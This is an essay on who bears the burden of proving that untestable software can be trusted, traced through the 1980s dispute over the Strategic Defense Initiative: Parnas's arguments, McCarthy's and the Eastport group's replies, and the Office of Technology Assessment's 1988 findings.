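# Who must prove a system can be trusted: the burden of proof from missile defense software to frontier AI

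## The missile shield of 1983 and the parts of a burden of proof

Whoever carries the burden of proof must supply convincing evidence for a claim, and loses the decision if the evidence falls short. Courts have settled rules about who carries this burden, but governments and engineers often have none. The lack of rules matters most for systems that nobody can test under real conditions, such as a defense against a full nuclear attack, whose first realistic trial would be the war itself. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US program announced in 1983 to defend against nuclear missiles, set off a long argument over whether anyone could have good grounds to trust the software at its center. Related questions came back in 2023 and 2024, with proposals to license frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and to make its developers show that their models are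 safe.

### Reagan's speech and the SDI Organization

President Ronald Reagan raised the idea of a missile shield near the end of a televised speech on 23 March 1983. Most of the speech, *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (Reagan, 1983), defended his military budget and compared Soviet and American arsenals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of its 4,500 words had nothing to do with missile defense.

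The passage people remember also circulates on its own, as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). American security then rested on deterring a Soviet attack with the threat of retaliation. Reagan asked whether the country could instead stop the missiles in flight, and he called on scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that there would be failures and that the work might not be complete by the end of the century, and he said the retaliatory forces had to stay in the meantime. He directed only an effort to define a research program and did not order anything built.

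Two study groups then examined the idea for the administration. One, led by former NASA head James Fletcher, devoted a whole volume of its report to battle management, communications and data processing. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (DiMaggio, Manfredi and Hildreth, 1986), a primer for Congress, describes what followed. The administration set up the research program in January 1984. In March, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson became director of a new SDI Organization, which reported directly to the Secretary of Defense and combined the separate work of the armed services and the Pentagon's research agency. The organization expected to spend about $26 billion over five to seven years. By one estimate, missile defense research would have received about $12 billion over the same period without the new program.

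By late 1985 the organization favored a design with seven roughly independent layers of weapons: two to attack missiles as they rose, three to attack warheads in space, and two to attack whatever came down. Ideally each layer would let through no more than about 20 percent of its targets. If each let through 20 percent and the layers failed independently, about 13 in a million targets would get past all seven (0.2 to the seventh power). The design therefore relied heavily on independence. A fault that disrupted several layers at once would invalidate this estimate, and the software linking the layers was an obvious place for such a fault.

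### What the battle management software had to do

Battle management software would track missiles, assign weapons to them and coordinate the defense. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* divides a missile's flight into phases, which show why this job was so hard. During the boost phase, which lasts only a few minutes, the rocket burns brightly and is large, fragile and easy to find. It then releases a "bus" carrying around ten reentry vehicles, the shells that hold the warheads. The bus sends each one off on a slightly different path, perhaps with decoys alongside. The coast through space takes 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile. The last phase, after the objects meet the atmosphere, may leave the defense as little as 40 seconds.

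A hit in the first few minutes would therefore remove ten warheads and their decoys with one shot, but few weapons would be in position to fire. The study group assumed orbiting weapons with a range of about 2,000 kilometers, so each platform covered about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every Soviet launch came from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the orbiting force could fire during boost. In simulations, 30 to 40 percent could fire during the coasting phase. As the platforms moved, the set of weapons within reach of a given target changed from minute to minute.

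*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) lists the functions the software would have to perform. It would have to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack, determine where the attack came from and what it was likely to hit, and calculate each missile's path. It would have to assign targets to particular sensors and weapons through all three phases, while telling warheads from decoys. It would also have to control each weapon in detail and judge after each shot whether the target had been destroyed. After a miss, it would have to assign another weapon to the same target with less time left.

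The study group defined battle management more narrowly, as the coordination among sensors and weapons. It treated the sensors and weapons themselves as something like a computer's printers and disk drives, each with its own fairly ordinary software. Some coordination was local, such as combining the views of two sensors to fix an object's position. Regional coordination had to ensure that every target drew fire and that two weapons did not waste shots on the same one. Setting priorities among incoming warheads, so that no single area's last line of defense was overwhelmed, required information from everywhere. The gravest decisions went to the command authority.

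According to DiMaggio and colleagues, the system would have to identify tens of thousands of objects in a full attack. Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, reports that the Fletcher group expected the software to be more complex and difficult than any earlier civil or military project. An early estimate was 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later estimated more than 40 million. Human operators would have had little chance to correct a mistake in the roughly half an hour between launch and impact. The study group acknowledged that the system could never be tested at full scale short of war, which was also true of the American missiles meant for retaliation.

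### The computing panel of 1985

Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, recalls that the SDI Organization asked him in May 1985 to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. Parnas was a software engineer with long experience of military programs. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), a report in the *New York Times*, says he was one of nine scientists approached, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June, arguing that nobody could ever trust the software. The panel carried on under Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California. It met for 17 days that summer and reported in December as the Eastport Study Group, listing eight members.

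The sponsor instructed the panel to devise a computing and communications response to the battle management problem and to recommend a research program for carrying it out. The instructions set no required level of reliability for the software, and they did not specify what should happen if the experts could find no way to establish that it had reached one.

### Claim, party, standard, judge and default

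Those omissions are easier to see with the burden of proof taken apart. It has five parts:

- the claim at issue;
- the party who must show that the claim is true;
- the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the claim is accepted;
- the judge, who decides whether the evidence meets the standard;
- the default, meaning what happens while the question is unsettled.

In a criminal trial, the claim is that the accused committed the crime. The prosecution must prove it, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a jury usually decides whether the prosecution has met that standard. If the jurors still have a reasonable doubt, they must acquit.

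The default alone can decide a case. Suppose a railway is considering a new signal controller, and everyone agrees that dangerous failures must be rarer than one in 10,000 operations. A laboratory simulates 1,000 operations and sees no dangerous failure. A controller with a dangerous failure rate of one in 1,000, ten times the limit, would still produce that result about 37 percent of the time. One with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce it about 90 percent of the time. The result therefore favors the lower rate somewhat but comes nowhere near ruling out the higher one.

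If the railway keeps new equipment out of service until the supplier shows that it meets the limit, the trains go on using the old signals, because the supplier has not shown this. If the railway instead installs new equipment unless an objector shows that it breaks the limit, it installs the controller, because no objector has shown that either. The laboratory's report is the same in both cases. Neither default is free of risk, since the old signals may be worse than the new ones.

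Lawyers also distinguish between the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the judge to take a point seriously, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if doubt remains at the end. The two burdens can fall on different sides. In most American states, a defendant who pleads self-defense has to point to some evidence for it, or the plea fails. Once he has done so, the prosecution must disprove the plea beyond reasonable doubt, so he wins if the jury cannot make up its mind.

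The same is true of the signal controller. Suppose the railway keeps new equipment out until the supplier proves its case, and an objector points out that the laboratory never simulated a power cut. The supplier now needs an answer and may well commission more tests, and the objector may then have to produce evidence in turn. This exchange can go on for months, but the supplier still loses if the matter stays in doubt. A rule that only requires the supplier to hand over its test results is much weaker, because it creates a duty to produce evidence without settling who loses when the evidence is ambiguous.

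### Where the burden lay in SDI

For SDI, the claim itself was in dispute. Some people took "impotent and obsolete" to require a defense that stopped every missile. Others, as DiMaggio and colleagues report, thought it enough to stop so many that no rational enemy would base a plan on the few that got through, especially since he couldn't know in advance which ones they would be. The Eastport Study Group expected still less of early deployments, whose main value would be to make Soviet planners unsure of success. Software good enough to create that uncertainty might be far from good enough to stop every missile.

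The administration did publish a partial standard. Paul Nitze, an adviser to the president, said that a defense had to survive attack and be "cost effective at the margin", which meant that adding more defense had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add missiles. DiMaggio and colleagues observed that the system would also have to work, and that nobody yet knew how effective it needed to be or how to measure its effectiveness beforehand with enough confidence to justify building it. Both questions apply directly to the software, and a cost limit does little to help someone decide whether to trust a program that has never faced a real attack.

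It was clearer who would judge. The research was meant to give a future president and Congress the technical knowledge to decide in the early 1990s whether to deploy a shield. Until then, by default, no shield would go into service, and a decision to stop or to study further would have left that unchanged. On paper, then, those who wanted to deploy a shield had to make the case for it.

Funding research was a separate decision from deploying a shield, and it required much less proof. Commander James Offutt, an SDI official, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable, but said the purpose of a research program was to find better ones. His admission thus became a reason to fund research, though it would have counted heavily against putting a shield into orbit. He was also convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic testing.

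"Burden of proof" is often a later reader's name for what the critics argued. Adams describes the controversy as one over the reliability, dependability and trustworthiness of the software, and much of it mixed questions that the five parts would keep separate. One question was feasibility, or whether engineers could build the system. Another was trustworthiness, which here means that someone would have good reason beforehand to believe the system had no catastrophic flaw. A program may be sound without anybody being in a position to know it. A third question was deployment, since a government might field a defense it did not fully trust, hoping that an enemy would not gamble on its failure. Parnas argued about feasibility and trust in the same essays, but he separated them in his interview with Mohr. "The worst thing," he said, "is that we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it."

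## 1985: Parnas's case that the software could never be trusted

David Parnas was already a military insider when he joined the SDI panel. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* (1985), and in 1978 he began a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon delivery software of a fighter jet. He reached his view of SDI after the panel's first meeting and two more weeks of writing papers on the problems the software posed. He sent eight short essays to the SDI Organization with his resignation letter, and two scientific magazines printed them later that year.

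Parnas wrote that his conclusions came from more than 20 years of research on software, not from political judgments. The first three of his eight essays explain why software in general is unreliable, why SDI software would be worse, and why the usual way of writing programs could not produce it. Because SDI was a research program, its supporters could always answer that better methods were on the way, so the next four essays examine the methods that people had most hope for. In the last essay, he rejects the fallback argument that the government should fund the work for its science even if no shield came of it, because he thought military funding was an inefficient way to get good science.

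### Why software differs from other engineering

Buyers can expect most engineering products to be correctly designed by the time they go on sale, but they expect software to have bugs, and it often comes with a disclaimer instead of a warranty. Parnas attributed this to the nature of software rather than to incompetent programmers, since the best programmers in the world had the same trouble.

Much of traditional engineering deals with systems described by continuous functions, where a small change in input causes only a small change in output. An engineer who has measured how far a beam bends under one ton and under two can say with some confidence how far it will bend under one and a half. This reasoning fails for digital systems because they have separate states. A program may handle one value correctly and fail disastrously on the next because the second value sends it down a different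 branch.

Before computers, engineers dealt with the problem by testing every state, since a typical device had few of them. Software has far too many states for this. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of a few small circuits, so they can test one such circuit exhaustively and rely on the repetition. Programmers seldom have a good reason to write software with this kind of repetition.

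Parnas saw two partial remedies. The first is to divide a large program into modules small enough for someone to analyze completely. It is then difficult to analyze how the modules affect one another, because thirty modules with two possible states each have more than a billion combinations. The second is to replace the older mathematics with mathematical logic, which does not need continuity. But the logical expressions that describe a real program were so long that they were often harder to understand than the program itself.

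All of this is compatible with trusting some software, such as the programs that ran the telephone exchanges callers relied on in 1985. Analysis and laboratory testing leave errors behind, which engineers then find and correct over a long period of real use. Parnas's case against SDI depends on the claim that its software could have no such period.

### Six properties of the SDI software

Programmers who write software to aim weapons have to make assumptions about the targets. They use these to decide how the program will recognize an object, how often it will take readings and how it will filter out noise. Soviet engineers would know the real characteristics of their warheads and decoys, and could change some of them on the day of the attack. Parnas expected software written without this knowledge to contain "subtle but fatal errors".

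The attack would also damage the defense, a network of computers, sensors and weapons, and nobody could say beforehand which parts would still be running or how well they could communicate. Engineers do build systems that keep working after losing components, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when the likely failures were predictable from past experience, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought that none of these conditions would hold for SDI. The seven-layer design relied on failures being independent, but an enemy would be trying to make many things fail at once.

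Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, and without such testing, Parnas wrote, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system." He compared it with military aircraft software, which he knew well. Even a minor change to that software led to extensive ground tests and then to flight tests that came close to battle conditions, and bugs still appeared in combat. He knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive realistic testing.

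Other weapons software became reliable partly because people repaired it in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for anyone to find a fault, correct the program and reinstall it.

The calculations would also have fixed deadlines, because a firing solution is useless once the missile has moved out of range. To guarantee that a program meets its deadlines, engineers usually work out at least part of its schedule in advance, based on the heaviest load it will face. For SDI, the load would depend on the number and kind of objects the enemy launched, and the available computing power would depend on how much of the system survived. Parnas concluded that nobody could predict even the worst case with confidence.

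Parnas also argued that most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, and that their designers would keep altering them for years after deployment. The battle management software would have to join all these programs together while each changed separately. In his experience, larger software was harder to build, and each independently modifiable part and each interface between parts added to the difficulty. Constant change also weakens whatever testing is possible, since a successful trial of last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's.

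Parnas's argument did not depend on the software's size, however. He said so at a 1985 debate at MIT, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article on teaching the dispute to computing students. Bowyer reduces the argument to three premises that could also hold for a much smaller program: nobody can know the specifications because they depend on what an enemy does, nobody can test the software under fully realistic conditions, and nobody can repair it during an attack.

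### Why better methods would not close the gap

Parnas thought that most programmers worked by trying to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do first, then what it should do next, and so on. This works for small problems. Once a program has branches and loops, it can reach the same point by many routes, and the programmer has to remember what is true on each. When several events can arrive in any order, or several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to think through. Programmers then need extensive testing even to begin to find the errors, and some still get past it. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle launch that an unlucky combination of sequences had delayed a few years earlier. The usual method therefore relied most heavily on testing in systems like SDI's, which could not be tested.

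Parnas had spent much of his career on better ways to build software, such as dividing it carefully into modules. He expected further research to improve these methods, but not enough for a strategic defense.

Artificial intelligence was another hope. Parnas complained that people used the name for two different things. One was any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence, which is a goal rather than a particular technique. The other was heuristic or rule-based programming, in which programmers study how human experts solve a problem and turn their rules of thumb into code. He objected that such rules are often incomplete and inconsistent. Programmers add another rule each time the old ones handle a case badly, and the resulting program's behavior is hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones. The objection is especially strong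 for SDI, because the method depends on meeting the hard cases and no expert had ever fought such a battle.

Automatic programming meant having a computer write the program from a description of what it should do. Parnas saw this as programming in a more convenient language. It could prevent some clerical mistakes, but somebody would still have to write the description, and any mistake in it would end up in the code.

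The same difficulty limited program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program matches its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. Parnas wrote that researchers were still far from being able to verify even small software systems this way. Faster computers and better logic might one day remove that obstacle, but the specification would still be missing. Suppose engineers prove that a program will classify every object with a certain heat pattern as a warhead. Even if the proof is flawless, an enemy can defeat the program with a cooled warhead or a heated decoy. Bowyer thinks this point alone is enough to convince many people, because without a known specification nobody can tell whether they have written the program they needed.

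A later case supports Parnas. A former employee of the contractor TRW alleged that its software was worse at telling warheads from decoys than the company had reported. Bowyer recounts that a review team found the programs well designed and said they would work properly if the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Simulation has a similar limit. It can expose many errors, but the people who write the simulated attack have to guess about the enemy, and their guesses may well be the same ones that went into the defense.

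### What Parnas concluded, and why trust mattered

Parnas ended his essay on the SDI software by writing that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." This is a weaker claim than saying the software could not work. A sound program would have passed the same tests as one whose errors appear only in a real attack, so a president could not tell from the results which one he had.

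Parnas did not always keep to the weaker claim. When he introduced the essays, he spoke of systems that "cannot be built", and he told the Los Angeles Times that SDI research was going to fail. His reasons support these stronger claims less well. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied in a *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science rules out correct programs of any given length. That answers the claim that the software was impossible, but both men's statements allow for a correct program that nobody can recognize as correct.

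At the MIT debate, according to Bowyer, Parnas suggested that it would be enough to be as confident in SDI as people are that their car will start when they turn the key. This is a modest standard, well short of mathematical certainty. But drivers have started their cars hundreds of times, in all weathers, and had them repaired when they failed, whereas nobody would have started SDI even once before having to rely on it.

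Even if the shield might work, the government needed to be able to trust it because of what Reagan wanted it for. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989), a history of the program, stresses that he meant to protect people and not just missile launchers, and that he hoped to replace deterrence rather than add a partial defense to a strong offense. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987), a German article on why he would not work on SDI, Parnas likewise recalls being told that it was a way out of the arms race and would end the fear of nuclear weapons.

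A country would have to decide before any attack whether to give up its retaliatory missiles. If its leaders doubted the shield, they would keep the missiles, however good the shield really was. Parnas therefore wrote in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that an untrustworthy SDI "will not allow us to abandon deterrence". Soviet planners, meanwhile, could not be sure that the shield would fail, so they might build more missiles to get through it. Parnas made a similar prediction in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*, where he said that even developing the technology would stimulate countermeasures and more nuclear weapons.

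Parnas claimed that SDI's supporters could never produce the evidence needed to rely on it, so the existing policy of deterrence would have to continue. He did not claim to have shown that SDI would fail in battle. But to call the research a waste, he also had to show that no future method would change this, which put a burden of proof on him. He supported this further claim partly with experience of existing methods, which is weaker evidence about all future ones. His point about unknown specifications gives firmer support because it does not depend on the state of programming in 1985.

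### The duty to say so

Parnas thought that an engineer who reached this conclusion had to tell the sponsor and the public. In his resignation letter, which Mohr quotes, he wrote that scientists should reply to Reagan that they had "no technological magic". He also predicted that the SDI Organization would easily find experts who disagreed with him, but he thought some of them should be discounted because many researchers saw the program as a "pot of gold". In the *Peace Magazine* interview, he said that scientists who knew the shield Reagan described was not real had repeatedly told him the program was good for their laboratories.

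This is evidence about motives and does not show that the experts were wrong. But it matters for deciding who should judge, because the organization that wanted the system chose and paid its technical advisers. Parnas had his own views too. In 1985 he said he had not previously objected to defense work, but by early 1987 he wanted no more contracts with the US military, which he no longer considered a force for security. His view changed after he wrote the essays, and readers can check the essays' reasoning without sharing his later view.

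Parnas expected to lose his military contracts for speaking out, and was surprised when he did not. No professional body had the power to approve or reject the SDI software, so such a warning depended on individuals willing to give it. Parnas still saw this gap in *Software Engineering* (Parnas, 2021), where he contrasted software developers with engineers, lawyers and doctors, whose professions have an authority that certifies competent practitioners and acts against bad ones, and laws that reserve certain work for them.

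### How much depends on the enemy and on perfection

Parts of Parnas's argument apply to nearly all software. Any large program has too many states to test exhaustively, and any team can misunderstand what its program should do. If these points alone ruled out trusting software, they would also rule out trusting it in aircraft and hospital equipment, so Parnas needed a reason specific to SDI.

An intelligent enemy causes much of the difficulty. Bowyer compares SDI with a chess program, a telephone exchange, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet, and finds that only SDI has every source of difficulty on the list. The fighter comes closest, because it also faces an opponent who wants to fool it, but air forces fly fighters many times and correct the faults they find. A power plant involves complicated physics, but the physics does not change in response to the operators'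 plans. An enemy can study the defense and choose the situation its designers prepared for least, so success in many trials is a poor guide to how the defense will perform.

A system can lack a realistic rehearsal even when it has no enemy. Engineers who built a system to deflect an asteroid might get only one real chance to use it. But they could practice on other asteroids, and the real one would not be designed to exploit their mistakes. They might also be able to wait if something went wrong. Parnas made this last point about the space shuttle. NASA could postpone a launch until the final second, but the United States could not postpone a Soviet attack.

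A missile shield has to be nearly perfect. If an enemy launched 10,000 warheads, a shield that stopped 99 percent of them would be a remarkable success by the standards of any earlier air defense, but the 100 that got through would still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear retaliation tolerates failure much better. The armed services can test-fire missiles one at a time, and if a third of them failed in war, the rest would still do terrible damage. People can therefore rely on a retaliatory force that nobody has tested at full scale and refuse to rely on a shield without contradicting themselves.

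Parnas's conclusion is weaker if the shield only has to stop some of the missiles, because many small errors then become tolerable. But a single hidden fault could still disable most of the shield, and no realistic trial would have ruled that fault out. If the goal is only to make an attacker hesitate, this uncertainty can help the defender, since the attacker does not know whether the shield will work either. Parnas's argument is strongest against the goal Reagan announced, a defense good enough to replace deterrence.

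Smaller attacks raise a harder problem for Parnas. Bowyer observes that many people accept the argument for a full Soviet attack but think a defense against a handful of missiles might be possible, although the three premises seem to apply to both. His explanation is that engineers could give the smaller system ample spare capacity, much as they make a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. This would address many of the worries about overload, missed deadlines and lost components. It would help less against an unfamiliar decoy, because a computer with time to spare can still mistake it for a warhead.

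## 1985 to 1988: the replies and the congressional assessment

*Science* reported on Parnas's resignation on 26 July 1985, and two days later John McCarthy was drafting a reply. Other supporters of SDI answered Parnas over the next few years. Some wanted the critics to prove that the software was impossible. Others accepted that the builders had some burden of proof and looked for a design that would let them meet it, or argued that a shield could be useful without anyone fully trusting it.

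### McCarthy and the telephone network

The article in *Science* said Parnas believed that "inherent limitations in software reliability" made SDI's goal unattainable. It also quoted Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy, who denied in the *Statement on SDI* that computer science set any such limit, cited AT&T's telephone switching system as a large program that had succeeded. He put it at close to 50 million lines. Success depended on a clear plan, adequate management, sufficient resources and basic technical feasibility.

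This is a good answer to Ralston, but to refute Parnas, McCarthy needed a way to tell a sound program from a fatally flawed one before a war. He began to describe one in his drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He wrote that engineers could build simulated environments more demanding than they expected the real world to be, and that they could prove parts of a program correct and have a computer check the proofs. Many existing programs, he noted, already had parts for emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage. He added that AT&T's program had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it end to end.

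The telephone example was McCarthy's best evidence, because it concerned a program's first day in service. But people who designed and maintained those switching systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories gave Congress a different account. In a letter quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. They estimated that new software had about one error per thousand lines at that point, and wrote that extensive testing and simulation could not find these errors. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with 10,000 errors. Both accounts could be true, because a telephone network can carry most calls even with thousands of minor errors. When an exchange fails badly, the company can send calls around it or reinstall the old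 equipment.

McCarthy's other proposal, mathematical proof, depended on a model of the enemy. He wrote that programmers would need a program that simulated the environment before they could verify how the defense interacted with it. He recognized that such models would be uncertain and wanted the software to adapt to that, but he did not explain how anyone could check that it would adapt to a countermeasure missing from the model.

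He also objected that nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons, so the computing requirements were unknown and the critics could argue only in general terms. This was a fair criticism of those who relied on line counts, but less fair to Parnas, whose argument did not depend on the program's size. It also weakened the case for McCarthy's side, because nobody could show that a program would meet requirements that did not yet exist.

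By December, in a later draft of the *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy granted that the critics had identified real difficulties, but he thought they had jumped to the conclusion that these could not be overcome. He proposed a survey of earlier large systems to find what share of their failures, delays, cost overruns and total costs came from software. His impression, "based merely on having read the newspapers", was that hardware caused far more trouble, so SDI could spend extra money and time on its programs. The survey would have been useful for planning a budget but less useful for judging whether the software could be trusted, because engineers had corrected the programs in many of those systems over years of use.

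McCarthy was in effect asking the critics to prove that a missile defense system could not work. That can be a reasonable demand when a government is only deciding whether to fund research. It would be a reckless rule for deciding whether to rely on the system, because an untested system would pass unless someone proved that it had to fail. McCarthy was defending a research program and did not argue for deployment on those terms.

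### The Eastport group's loosely coordinated design

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, conceded more to him. In its December report, the group wrote that software technology was developing against "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability. It did not expect better programming methods to remove those limits, so it wanted the shield's designers to make the programmers' job easier.

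The group complained that contractors were doing the opposite. They designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an accessory that would make up less than 5 percent of the total cost. They also closely followed the Fletcher report's example of a defense that kept one central file of every object in flight, although the panel had warned that the example was not a design manual.

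The Eastport group preferred to divide the orbiting platforms into "battle groups", whose membership would change as the platforms moved. Each battle group would do most of its work locally and pass condensed information upward. A missile defense could tolerate this loose coordination because it could waste a second shot on the same warhead and still function. A bank's computers, by contrast, have to agree on every transaction, because losing even a small one can make the whole record wrong. The Eastport group reported that in certain cases tight coordination of the weapons, to cover every target and avoid double shooting, improved performance by only about 20 percent. It kept tight coordination for the central command and for combining the views of neighboring sensors.

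The design was meant mainly to make testing more informative. Nobody had ever fired the whole American nuclear force at once, and the group asked why people were still confident in it. One reason was that missiles mostly fail independently. If a type of missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80 percent of a large salvo to be on target. Another was that the force included several kinds of weapon, so a Soviet countermeasure to one would not stop the others.

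If battle groups were nearly as independent as missiles, engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform. They could not do this with a tightly coordinated system, because it might run perfectly under a light load but fail when a heavier load caused an unexpected combination of delays and faults. The Eastport group also recommended simulating very large numbers of battles, and feeding simulated data to the platforms after deployment to see how they responded.

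This proposal left the burden of proof with the builders and was meant to give them a practical way to meet it. The group concluded that battle management software was feasible with technology that "could be developed within the next several years", but this was a forecast about an architecture nobody had yet designed.

The comparison with missiles also has a weakness. A valve that sticks in one missile need not stick in the next, but battle groups would probably run copies of the same program. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) pointed out that a copy of a faulty software component fails under exactly the same conditions as the original. Suppose ten groups all succeed in tests against a decoy that engineers invented. If the enemy uses a different decoy that fools the program, it may fool every group in orbit, so the ten successes would be close to a single piece of evidence about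 how the groups would handle it.

OTA doubted the savings too. The Eastport group had not released the analysis behind its 20 percent figure, so others could not check it. Groups that shared less information might each have to track more objects and tell warheads from decoys, which would make their programs more complex. Procedures for reliably exchanging a little tracking data would also be about as hard to design as those for exchanging a lot.

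### The debate at MIT

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sponsored a debate at MIT in 1985 on whether the computing requirements of "Star Wars" could be met. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, another member, argued that they could be, against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Bowyer recounts that the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, said the planners wanted "a consistent distributed database", meaning that many scattered computers would have to hold the same record of the battle as it changed. The Eastport design was partly an attempt to avoid needing such a database.

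Seitz argued from the panel's findings that the choice of architecture mattered much more than the choice of programming technique. Engineers understood hierarchies well, and a hierarchy would fit the physical layout of the defense and divide the software into modules that were easier to build and test. Cohen cited the space shuttle as a precedent for large, complex software, which led to Parnas's reply about postponing a launch.

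In Bowyer's paraphrase, Parnas answered Seitz that it did not matter what anyone built or how, because they would have no way to test that it met the requirements. Bowyer admits that he oversimplifies when he sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." He expects most students who study the two presentations to find that Seitz did not refute Parnas.

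That summary is slightly unfair to Seitz's side, since the Eastport report did offer an answer about testing. A looser design would give one battle group's failure fewer ways to spread to another. Tests of separate parts could show that a group handled the attack its designers had imagined, but not that the designers had imagined the right attack, so Parnas's point about unknown specifications still held.

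### Deterrence by an imperfect shield

Even if Parnas was right about the software, a government might have reasons to build a missile defense it could not trust. McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." Deterrence depends more on whether the attacker doubts its attack would succeed than on whether the defender trusts the system.

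By 1987 the SDI Organization had built its plans around this idea. OTA describes three phases of deployment. The first would only make Soviet planners less confident about the outcome of an attack, the second would protect many military targets, and the third would eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The organization maintained that neither it nor Reagan had ever adopted the goal of a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet force.

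OTA gave an example of how a weak defense might still protect some targets. Suppose 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 missile silos or similar targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it chooses warheads at random, half of them get through and about 312 targets survive. If it starts with the targets facing a single warhead, it saves all 500 of them with 500 interceptors. It can then use three interceptors to save each of another 166 targets, for a total of 666.

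The tactic more than doubles the number of survivors, but it would do little for a city, where an attacker can aim at many points and fire can spread even if the defense protects some of them. It also requires the software to work out where each warhead is going and ignore the decoys.

The argument from uncertainty therefore replaced Reagan's claim with one that was easier to support. A shield that only adds to the threat of retaliation can be held to a much lower standard of proof than one meant to replace that threat. OTA accepted that Soviet leaders might hesitate if they had some reason to think the defense would work, and that the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable in an early system with little effect on the strategic balance. But it added that the United States would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system in which it had little confidence.

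Even under the lower standard, supporters had to show that the extra uncertainty was worth the expense. OTA listed several objections. Many people thought the threat of retaliation already deterred an attack, and Soviet planners already had to allow for missiles that failed. The United States could complicate their plans more cheaply, for example by making its own missiles mobile. If the Soviet Union built its own shield, American retaliation would become less certain too. A saboteur could also remove the Soviets' uncertainty by planting a fault in the software, leaving their leaders confident that the American shield would fail while Americans went on relying on it.

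### What the Office of Technology Assessment found

In its appropriations law for fiscal 1986, Congress ordered a study of SDI from its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and asked specifically about the software. Parnas, Seitz and Victor Vyssotsky sat on the advisory panel. Vyssotsky had been responsible for the software of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defense. OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions. It delivered a classified version in August 1987 and published the report in May 1988 without three chapters on countermeasures and survivability, which the Defense Department still would not release.

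OTA judged that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It gave no figure, but explained that it meant a probability "large enough to take seriously". It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. By that definition, a shield designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer.

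It had good reason not to give one. Engineers often rate hardware by the average time between failures, assuming that parts fail at random and that a spare will restore the system. Software fails when a particular input meets a particular internal state, so a spare copy does not help. OTA also considered a measure from Parnas, the probability that a catastrophic flaw remains after testing. Testers might in principle show that this probability was below, say, one in 1,000 by running the program on randomly chosen inputs and internal states. But they would need to recognize a catastrophic result when they saw one and to know the full range of possible inputs, which for SDI meant knowing what the enemy would do.

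Simulation had the same problem. Engineers usually check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens. They could hardly do this for an atmosphere disturbed by many nuclear explosions, or for countermeasures that the Soviet Union had not revealed. Repeated failures in a simulator would show that the software was not dependable, but success would justify only "some confidence", and nobody could measure how much.

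OTA also compared SDI with systems that people did trust, using seven characteristics of dependable systems. The telephone network had all of them:

- long and hard use;
- a predictable environment;
- a low cost of failure;
- stable requirements;
- well-understood predecessors;
- a simple design;
- disciplined development.

SDI lacked the first five, and it was too early to judge the other two. Safeguard was an intermediate case, with stable requirements and predecessors going back to the anti-aircraft gun directors of the Second World War. But it had never been used in battle, and its tests had involved only one or two missiles at a time.

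OTA thought the software might never pass even its peacetime tests. Each new Soviet missile or countermeasure could force a change in the programs, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software changed. In large systems that change constantly, repairs can eventually introduce errors faster than they remove them, and the programmers then have to start again.

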